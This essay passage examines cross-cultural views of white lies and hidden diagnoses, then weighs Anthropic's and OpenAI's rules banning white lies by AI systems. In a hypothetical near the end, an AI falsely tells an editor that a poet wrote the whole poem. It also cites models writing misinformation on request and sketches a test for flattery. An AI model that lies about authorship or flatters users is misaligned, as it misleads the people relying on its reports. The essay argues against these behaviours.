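Doctors and families in many countries have traditionally hidden a fatal illness from the patient. This is harder to judge than a lie about a scarf, because the truth may cause great distress but also lets patients choose their treatment and say goodbye. The deception can also take the form of a doctor's silence, which isn't a lie, as well as an outright lie such as a relative saying "it's only an ulcer."

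For *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy*, Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues (1995) interviewed 800 people aged 65 and over at 31 senior centers in Los Angeles County, 200 from each of four ethnic groups. The interviewers described a patient with incurable cancer that had spread, then asked whether the doctor should tell the patient about the cancer and the likelihood of dying from it. They also asked who should decide about life support.

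| Group | Tell the patient about the cancer | Tell the patient it will probably be fatal | Patient should decide about life support |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 88% | 63% | 60% |
| European American | 87% | 69% | 65% |
| Mexican American | 65% | 48% | 41% |
| Korean American | 47% | 35% | 28% |

At least 90% of each group thought the doctor should tell the family, so the Korean and Mexican Americans who opposed telling the patient mostly wanted relatives to hear the news and carry the burden. *A Discourse of Relationships in Bioethics* uses a follow-up interview with a 79-year-old Korean American to illustrate the expectation that a family should shield a gravely ill member from the diagnosis while doing everything to keep that person alive.

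Ethnicity predicted the answers better than education, income or religion did. All four groups lived in the same county, and access to health care was unrelated to their views, so differences in available medicine probably explain little. Blackhall and colleagues conclude that the differences are cultural. Among Mexican Americans, 83% of those who used more English and mixed more with English speakers favored telling the patient about the cancer, compared with 60% of the rest.

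Even so, a cultural difference may be a difference in expectations about what the truth will do. Blackhall and colleagues cite research in which Latinos were more likely than Anglos to believe that cancer is a death sentence, and reports of Chinese and Ethiopian families who feared that patients would lose hope if told. Someone who thinks the news will hasten death has a strong reason to hide it, however much they value honesty. The interviewers did not ask how much harm people expected the truth to do.

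#### How practice changed

American doctors also used to hide cancer diagnoses from patients. Blackhall and colleagues cite a 1961 survey in which 90% of doctors did not tell patients they had cancer. In a 1979 repeat of the survey, 97% had a policy of telling them.

Japan later went through a similar change. According to Mori, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Communication in Cancer Care in Asia*, the share of Japanese cancer patients who learned their diagnosis from their doctors rose from about 14% in the 1980s to 74% in 2012 and over 90% in 2016. *Disclosure of cancer diagnosis and prognosis* links the early part of this rise to the spread of informed-consent policy from the early 1990s, though doctors often still hid a poor prognosis.

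Japanese patients' wishes don't seem to have been the main obstacle to telling them they had cancer. *Psychological process from hospitalization to death among uninformed terminal liver cancer patients* cites a survey in which more than 80% of patients said they would want to know if they had cancer, and a national study in which only 46% of terminal cancer patients had been told their diagnosis. Some doctors worried that they lacked the training to support a patient who became depressed. With better training, these doctors could tell more patients even if they valued honesty no more than before.

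Evidence from other places supports the same conclusion. In a Korean study that Mori and colleagues cite, around 80% of patients wanted to be told that their illness was terminal. *Disclosure of cancer diagnosis and quality of life in cancer patients* reports that data from terminally ill patients in Taiwan did not support the claim that their culture gave them different preferences about disclosure. It also gives an estimate that about 80% of doctors in Iran do not tell patients their diagnosis, although most patients want to know.

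Doctors can misjudge what patients want to be told. In *Truth Telling and Treatment Strategies in End-of-Life Care*, 98.1% of patients wanted to be told about a terminal condition, but 14.7% of doctors believed their patients would want only the family to know, or would not want to know at all.

Hiding a cancer diagnosis from a patient may not work. *Conspiracy of Silence in Head and Neck Cancer Diagnosis* describes a Chinese study of 97 patients who knew they had cancer. Sixty had found out for themselves, for example from medical records or changes in how their relatives behaved. Even if two families both want to spare the patient pain, they are making different choices if one expects to keep the secret and the other expects the patient to guess.

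Some of the change probably involves values. Mori and colleagues attribute the move towards openness in Asia partly to the global spread of liberal values. They also cite a systematic review in which Asian patients were less eager than Westerners to discuss how long they had to live, and more eager to have relatives present for bad news.

But shared Asian values can't explain the differences within East Asia. *Understanding the Influence of Culture on End-of-Life, Palliative, and Hospice Care* describes the region as collectivist and family-centered. Yet in a study of patients who died in palliative care units, doctors had explicitly told 4.8% of patients in Japan, 19.6% in Korea and 66.4% in Taiwan that death was near. They had told over 90% of families in all three places.

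The diagnosis case is therefore good evidence that practice can change within a generation and that custom is a poor guide to what patients want. It is weaker evidence about values, because the Japanese figures and the two American surveys of doctors describe practice and policy, which could change even if doctors valued honesty as much as before. Blackhall and colleagues did ask for opinions, but only once and only from older people.

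### Norms, institutions and leaving a relationship

Other people's behavior is part of the situation. If nearly everyone praises gifts, Anna's friend will expect praise, and even a polite silence may hurt. Anna then has a reason to lie even if she dislikes lying. The friend may also take the praise less seriously, in which case the lie does less harm.

Norms are hard to classify as either values or situations because other people's values are part of each person's situation. Norms can also last with little private support. If each doctor in a hospital hides diagnoses because colleagues seem to expect it, the practice may continue even if most of them would prefer to be open. For this reason, it is useful that Park and colleagues asked Koreans and Americans separate questions about what others do and what others approve of.

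Trust in institutions, such as the court in the car-accident story, is another feature of the situation. But weak institutions can shape values that outlast them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses research by Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen on the "culture of honor" in the American South, where men feel bound to answer an insult, with violence if necessary. Such cultures tend to develop among herders in remote places, where animals are easy to steal and the state can't prevent theft.

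Herding has nearly disappeared from the South and police are widely available, but the attitudes remain. Nisbett and Cohen sent employers letters from an invented job applicant with a criminal conviction. Southern employers responded more sympathetically than northern ones when the applicant had killed a man who taunted him about sleeping with his fiancée, but not when he had stolen a car. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Psychology* suggests that this case looks more like different values in similar conditions than similar values applied to different economic conditions, which some philosophers argue is often the case across cultures.

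Attitudes to lying could develop in the same way. Where officials demand bribes, parents may teach children that lying to an official is sensible, and the children may go on believing it after the officials become honest. To researchers comparing only present conditions, the difference would then seem to lie in values, even though past conditions had produced it. But values don't always persist like this. Singaporeans of Chinese ancestry were less accepting of modesty lies than participants in China, so local conditions can apparently matter more than ancestry.

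The ease of leaving a relationship, which Wang and Leung linked to how people treat liars, could raise or lower ratings of a lie's acceptability. If Anna will see her friend every day for 30 years, a blunt truth may cause lasting awkwardness, which favors the lie. But the friend also has 30 years to discover the lie. Researchers would have to ask participants which of these they considered.

### A study that could decide

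The simplest improvement would be to ask participants in each country what they expect as well as what they approve of. After reading about Anna, they could estimate three things:

- **Harm:** out of 100 people in the friend's position, how many would still be upset a week after hearing the truth?
- **Detection:** out of 100 such lies, how many would the listener eventually discover?
- **Wishes:** out of 100 people in the friend's position, how many would rather hear the truth?

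Counting people avoids some of the trouble with scales such as "somewhat harmful", which participants in different countries may use differently.

Researchers could then compare people from different countries who have the same expectations. If the original gap in ratings was 0.6 points and it fell to 0.1 in this comparison, differences in expectations would account for most of it. If it stayed near 0.5, people in these countries would probably differ in how they weigh harm and honesty, or in some expectation that nobody measured. Researchers should also check whether each extra unit of expected harm changes the ratings equally in each country, because people in countries with similar average ratings could still weigh harm differently.

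These answers alone would not prove that expectations cause the ratings. People who approve of a lie may justify their approval afterwards by saying that the truth would have been devastating. So researchers should also state the facts in the story and vary them at random. In one version, the friend has asked for a frank opinion because she is about to buy ten more scarves. In another, she can't return the scarf and has just lost her job. A final question should check whether participants believed these details, since someone who thinks no friend ever really wants frankness may ignore the request.

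Repeating Levine's four-way comparison in other countries would be a good start, and it wouldn't need large samples. If 67% of people in one country and 50% in another preferred the lie when the truth would hurt and be useless, a study of about 140 people per country would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The same method could be used for the diagnosis case. Some participants would read that the patient had asked the doctor to hide nothing, and others that the patient had said, "Tell my children, not me." Blackhall and colleagues advise doctors to ask patients which they prefer. If Korean and European Americans gave similar answers once they knew the patient's wishes, much of their disagreement would have been about what patients want. A difference in values would be the most likely explanation if many more Korean Americans still wanted to hide the illness from a patient who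 had asked to know everything, and if they expected the news to do no more harm than European Americans expected.

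## What the variation means for one rule on white lies by AI systems

A doctor can ask each patient how much they want to know, but a company that makes an AI system has to write its rule on honesty before it knows who will use the system, and the users live in many countries. Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading developers, both instruct their systems not to tell white lies, and neither makes an exception for any country or culture.

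An AI system may not believe anything, in which case it can't lie in the usual sense. A white lie by an AI system here means a kind or polite statement that contradicts what the same system would say if asked neutrally for an assessment.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI require

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its AI model, Claude, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave and is used in training. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Anthropic notes that many people think it's fine to say you love a gift you dislike, but writes that "Claude should not even tell white lies of this kind." Lying is not one of the constitution's absolute prohibitions, but Anthropic wants Claude to treat it almost as if it were.

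Anthropic argues that people need to be able to trust what AI systems tell them, and more so as the systems become more capable and influential. It doesn't argue that white lies are always wrong for people. Anthropic also rules out deliberately vague answers meant to placate someone, but Claude may still choose what to emphasize. If someone whose pet died of a preventable illness asks whether they could have done something, Claude can point out that hindsight makes things clear that weren't clear at the time.

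Claude's constitution discusses culture only in general terms. Anthropic wants people from many ethical traditions to recognize Claude's conduct as "nuanced, sensible, open-minded, and culturally savvy", which could affect Claude's tact but doesn't create an exception for white lies. Mowshowitz cites Alan Rozenshtein's criticism that the constitution is a WEIRD, or typically Western, version of virtue ethics. That may describe the whole document fairly, but the rule on white lies is stricter than ordinary Western morality. Two-thirds of Levine's American participants preferred a lie when the truth would be hurtful and useless.

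OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is the equivalent document for ChatGPT. In the October 2025 version, white lies that make the other person feel better "are not allowed". In one example, a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him, and the answer "I'm sure she'll forgive you if you're truly sorry" breaks the rule. The model may still give a natural reply to "how are you?" as long as it is unlikely to make the user think the model is human.

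OpenAI released another version in December 2025 (*Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, 2025). In March 2026, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) described the rule as following norms of politeness "while stopping short of white lies" that could amount to sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users to please them) and work against the user's interest. The October text rules out even harmless white lies, though the March wording could be read as allowing them.

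Users and developers can override OpenAI's default ban on white lies, but only with an explicit instruction. OpenAI also commits to never letting localization override rules at this level in its own consumer products, except to comply with the law. So ChatGPT should not flatter people just because they write from Hangzhou, but a user there can ask it to give only praise.

These rules describe how AI systems are meant to behave. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested six OpenAI models and found that they complied with the Model Spec on 72% to 89% of prompts. The 596 prompts cover 225 separate points, an average of fewer than three each, which is too few to show how often the models tell white lies. Anthropic also warns that Claude's answers may not always live up to its constitution.

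### Whether ratings of people apply to AI systems

Nearly all the ratings in the earlier sections concern people lying to people, and many reasons for excusing a white lie depend on a relationship. Le and Chopik (2025), in *Harnessing the benefits of honesty*, point out that telling someone you dislike their gift or cooking can damage a relationship that a kind lie may help preserve. Anna, for example, will keep seeing the friend who gave her the scarf. An AI system usually has no friendship with the user to protect and no face to lose by seeming rude. The user may still be embarrassed, but probably less than in front of a friend.

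People also consult AI systems for information, and a false answer defeats that purpose. But the Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* describes surveys in which 42.8% of participants used AI for emotional support or personal issues at least once a week. Someone who tells a chatbot about a bad day may want much the same thing from it as from a friend.

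#### Studies of lies by machines

In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) studied how people judge three kinds of deception by robots. As Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception* describes them, a care robot tells a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her late husband will be home soon, a housekeeping robot films a visitor without her knowledge, and a shop robot falsely complains about how it feels. According to The Star's *Sweet little lies* (2024), the almost 500 participants mostly tolerated the care robot's lie but were less tolerant of the other two.

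This suggests that people sometimes excuse a machine's lie for the same reasons they would excuse a person's. Levine's American participants also accepted lies to people who couldn't understand the truth. A woman with Alzheimer's disease may be unable to use the truth about her husband, but most people who ask a chatbot for advice can use an honest answer. The filming scenario also combines deception with an invasion of privacy, so it is hard to tell whether participants objected to the lie or the filming.

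People can enjoy a machine's deception and trust the machine less because of it. In *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025), a robot either handed over an object normally or teased the participant first, as Turkish ice cream sellers do with a cone. Participants enjoyed the teasing version much more, but rated the teasing robot less reliable, less transparent and less benevolent. A playful trick differs from a white lie because the participant soon discovers it, but the result is still a reason not to treat users' enjoyment of flattery as evidence that it does no harm.

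People in different countries may apply human norms to machines differently. LMU's *Philosophy* reports experiments in which people in the United States felt guilty about exploiting a cooperative person but not a cooperative machine, while people in Japan felt equally guilty about both. The experiments did not test what people want to hear from machines. But if Japanese users apply more of their ordinary social rules to machines than Americans do, any difference in how people in the two countries rate human lies could grow or shrink when an AI system tells the lie.

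#### Accepting a lie and wanting one

Even if the ratings carried over, they would show which lies people accept, not which lies they want. Someone who rates a friend's false compliment +1 may take a poem to an AI system because they expect it to be less polite than their friends. They might also want an adviser they can't see or question to follow a rule against lying with no exceptions, because if kind lies were allowed, they would have to guess which statements were true.

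We don't think OpenAI's survey of what people want from its models is evidence either way about white lies. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people living in 19 countries ranked possible answers to difficult prompts, and their rankings agreed closely with the Model Spec's principles on honesty and humility. But those principles concern expressing uncertainty and not overstepping, and the list of principles behind the prompts, given in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), doesn't include the rule against lying. All the participants also had to read English.

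### A weak poem in Hangzhou, Toronto and Berlin

Suppose three adults, in Hangzhou, Toronto and Berlin, each send an AI system a poem they have written and ask whether it is good. The poems are equally weak. Each has one striking image, and the rest is clichés. None of the adults says why they are asking. The table shows what each might hear under three policies.

| Policy | Hangzhou | Toronto | Berlin |
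|---|---|---|---|
| No white lies anywhere | Tactful but honest criticism | Same | Same |
| White lies allowed within limits | Honest criticism, unless the truth would hurt and be useless | Same | Same |
| Permission varies with culture | Possibly false praise | Unclear | Honest criticism |

#### No white lies anywhere

The best argument for a ban is that praise is useful only if the system sometimes withholds it. Suppose 100 people send in poems and 20 are good. If the system praises only those 20, praise means that a poem is good. If it praises all 100, a praised poem has only a 20% chance of being good. The people who wrote the good poems lose too, because they can't tell from the praise that theirs are good. A friend who praises everything creates the same problem on a small scale, but people learn which of their friends do this.

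An AI system can follow a ban on white lies without being blunt. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for an opinion of a haiku about fast food in a hotel room, and the haiku doesn't follow the traditional syllable pattern. The recommended answer praises its specific details, suggests adding a sensory one, and mentions that the pattern is different. The answer that breaks the rule is warm and contains nothing obviously false, but it doesn't mention the pattern. OpenAI's rule therefore requires more than avoiding false statements.

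Research on people gives this approach some support. According to Le and Chopik, honest negative feedback can improve relationships and help the recipient grow, particularly when the speaker gives it in a way that makes it easier to accept.

The ban seems hardest to defend when honesty helps nobody. Suppose the woman in Toronto read her poem at her mother's funeral yesterday and now asks whether it was good. She can't revise it, and criticism would only hurt. The system can truthfully say that the details about her mother's garden showed how closely she had paid attention. But if she asks again whether it was good, changing the subject will reveal the answer, and Anthropic doesn't want Claude to be deliberately vague. The developers accept that honesty will hurt some people in cases like this so that people can rely on the system in all other cases.

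#### White lies allowed everywhere within limits

Under this policy, the system could tell a white lie only if the truth would hurt and the user couldn't learn from it or act on it. This limit comes from Levine's research and would apply equally to everyone. The system could tell the woman in Toronto that her funeral poem was beautiful. If all three people could still revise their poems, they would get honest criticism, just as they would under a ban.

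The argument for letting AI systems tell white lies within limits is that it would spare people pointless pain and match what many people think is right. But the evidence for Levine's limit comes from Americans judging lies told by people, not by AI systems.

The system can rarely determine whether the limit applies. A user who seems to want comfort may be about to pay a printer for 500 copies. Some models also have trouble identifying why people tell white lies. In *TactfulToM* (2025), an English-language test, DeepSeek-v3 chose the right reason for a white lie from a list about 75% of the time, but explained the reason correctly in its own words only about 30% of the time. Newer models may do much better, but no model can infer a plan that the user hasn't mentioned.

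Developers would also need to permit kind lies without encouraging other kinds of lie. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) describes an attempt to push a model towards white lies or malicious ones by changing its internal activity in opposite directions. This kind of control might help, but the method was based on the assumption that the two kinds of lie were opposites. We wouldn't conclude from this work that a model trained to tell white lies would tell no other kind.

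Even if a system always judged correctly when to tell a white lie, its reassurance would comfort people less once they knew the rule allowed such lies. A grieving user who hears that her poem is beautiful would know that the system says this to grieving users whether or not it is true.

#### Permission that varies with culture

One argument for varying the rule is that a single default isn't neutral. Criticism that seems normal in Berlin may seem harsh in Hangzhou, and a company in California has no special authority to decide which reaction is right. The Collective Intelligence Project argues that universal, top-down rules for AI will fail because communities differ so much. In its findings on AI's effect on personal relationships, agreement ranged from 13% in Central Asia to 88% in Central America. OpenAI also accepts that no single default will satisfy everyone and suggests that future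 work could define several.

The regional figures are weaker than they look, partly because the question wasn't about lying. One survey in the series also had 1,058 participants from 70 countries, an average of about 15 per country, so a figure for Central Asia may rest on very few people.

A developer would have trouble using these studies to set permissions by country. The three-country survey might justify praising the poem in Hangzhou, but the study of filmed conversations doesn't, and that study gives no obvious setting for Toronto either. The German preference for blunt truths is the only finding that clearly supports one setting, and it comes from a sample of 20 people.

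The policy also conflicts with a basic idea of fairness. OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives the example of two students, Mike and Maria, who submit the same proof and should get the same score. If the system told the poet in Hangzhou that her poem was good and the poet in Berlin that an equally weak one needed work, it would be grading them by nationality. The poet in Hangzhou would lose the chance to improve because of a national average she did not choose.

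Adapting how the system delivers criticism is much easier to defend. It could begin with the poem's striking image for one user and its clichés for another, and both would still learn what was wrong with the poem.

### Why a country is a poor guide to a person

The gap between Chinese and Canadian ratings of the white lie in the three-country survey was small. Leaving ties aside, a randomly chosen person from China would rate the lie higher than a randomly chosen Canadian about 63 times in 100. If country made no difference, the figure would be 50.

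Age mattered more than country, with students in both countries more favorable to white lies than older adults. A developer who followed these ratings would build a system that flattered 20-year-olds in Hangzhou and Toronto and told 70-year-olds in both cities the truth. Few people would want that policy, though the data support it better than one based on country.

Bunkyo University in Japan has published results from a survey that asked people directly whether one should always be honest or sometimes has to lie, depending on the circumstances.

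| Country | Always be honest | Sometimes you have to lie |
|---|---|---|
| France | 60.0% | 38.6% |
| United Kingdom | 57.8% | 40.8% |
| Germany | 56.9% | 42.6% |
| Japan | 35.5% | 63.9% |
| South Korea | 26.8% | 72.8% |

The countries clearly differ, but in each a large minority disagrees with the majority. A system that assumed every German wanted constant honesty would be wrong about more than four in ten. If we picked one German and one Japanese person at random, the German would be stricter about 36% of the time, the Japanese person would be stricter about 15% of the time, and they would give the same answer nearly half the time. The question covers lies in general, so the split on white lies could be different.

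An individual's preferences are hard to predict, even from opinions about the exact question they asked. Hitzig and colleagues had participants write and rate criteria for a good answer to each prompt, then used the criteria to score new answers. The scores matched the group's preference between two answers about 75% of the time, but matched one person's choice only a little over 60% of the time (guessing would match 50%).

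The model would also have to estimate local norms accurately. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compares models' estimates with survey answers on behavior such as swearing and kissing. In 16 societies where the researchers prompted the models in a local language, the models' estimates varied only 58% to 82% as much as people's answers did. The correlations between estimates and answers ranged from 0.27 to 0.43 across the four models. Using the local language instead of English removed only 22% to 69% of the shortfall in variation. Models might do better on white lies than on swearing, but a developer would need to check this before letting them decide whom to deceive.

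Asking users what they want is simpler and more accurate. An AI system can ask a poet whether they want a detailed critique or just want to share the poem. If they only want to share it, the system doesn't need to give a verdict, true or false.

#### Disagreement and a single rule

People's disagreement about white lies doesn't show that a single rule is wrong. Patients differ in how much they want to know, but a hospital can still have one rule that doctors ask them first. A single rule can also be justified without agreement, for example because everyone needs to know what an AI system's praise means. The Collective Intelligence Project infers from variation in opinion that universal rules fail, without addressing either possibility.

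The choice between a ban and limited permission depends mostly on how well a system can recognize a harmless lie and how much each exception reduces trust. Cross-cultural ratings provide little evidence on either question, so the weakness of the cultural case for permitting white lies does not prove that a ban is right. We lean towards a ban, but would let users explicitly ask for something else, because an adult who requests only praise knows how much weight to give it.

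### Whether one rule produces the same behavior in every language

A model can follow the same rule better in some languages than in others. The closest evidence comes from *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), which measured how often models wrote misinformation on request. Llama-3.3-70B complied more than 97% of the time in Nepali, whatever region the false claim was about. GPT-4o's compliance rate was often 100% in Urdu but much lower in Igbo. Both models were also more cautious about false claims concerning the United States.

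Writing propaganda on request is very different from lying to spare a poet's feelings, and a model that doesn't reliably refuse to write propaganda could still avoid white lies. But the results are a good reason not to assume that a model tested for white lies in English will behave the same way in Mandarin or German.

A direct test could adapt the earlier idea of having people rate a story anonymously and then to its author's face. In each language, a model would grade an anonymous poem from 1 to 10, then grade it again in a separate conversation with someone who says they wrote it and are nervous about it. If the grade rose from 4 to 7 in Mandarin but only from 4 to 5 in German, the model would be flattering Mandarin speakers more. Researchers should also check whether the model still mentions the clichés, since it could raise the grade and still give an honest critique.

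### False modesty about who did the work

Modesty lies raise a different problem when the speaker is an AI system. Suppose the poet in Hangzhou has an AI system write most of her next poem. A magazine editor with access to the shared document asks the system whether it wrote any of the poem, and it answers that the poet wrote it all.

A person who said this would be giving up credit, which is why many Chinese participants approved of such denials. The AI system has no obvious use for the credit. Its denial mainly gives the editor false information about where the poem came from, which may decide whether the magazine publishes it. The same answer about a legal brief or software could also lead people to look in the wrong place for the source of an error. Approval of modest people is therefore a poor reason to allow these denials from AI systems, even where that approval is strongest.

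The system can be modest without lying. It could say that the poet chose the subject and rewrote the ending, and that the system drafted the rest. Answering thanks with a phrase like "it was nothing" is probably harmless too, because few users would take it as a claim about who wrote what.

OpenAI asks its models to be forthright about their capabilities and actions, which would normally rule out the denial to the editor, but developers can override this default. In one of OpenAI's examples, a company tells a bot named Fred not to reveal that it is based on GPT-4, and OpenAI approves of Fred's answer that it isn't sure. Anthropic lets companies give Claude another name and personality, but according to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, they can't have it give false information that could deceive the user.

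Understating ability can mislead people as well. If a system says it is bad at reading contracts when it usually gets them right, a user may ignore a correct warning about a clause. People might admire this modesty in a person, but the user needs to know how often the system is right.
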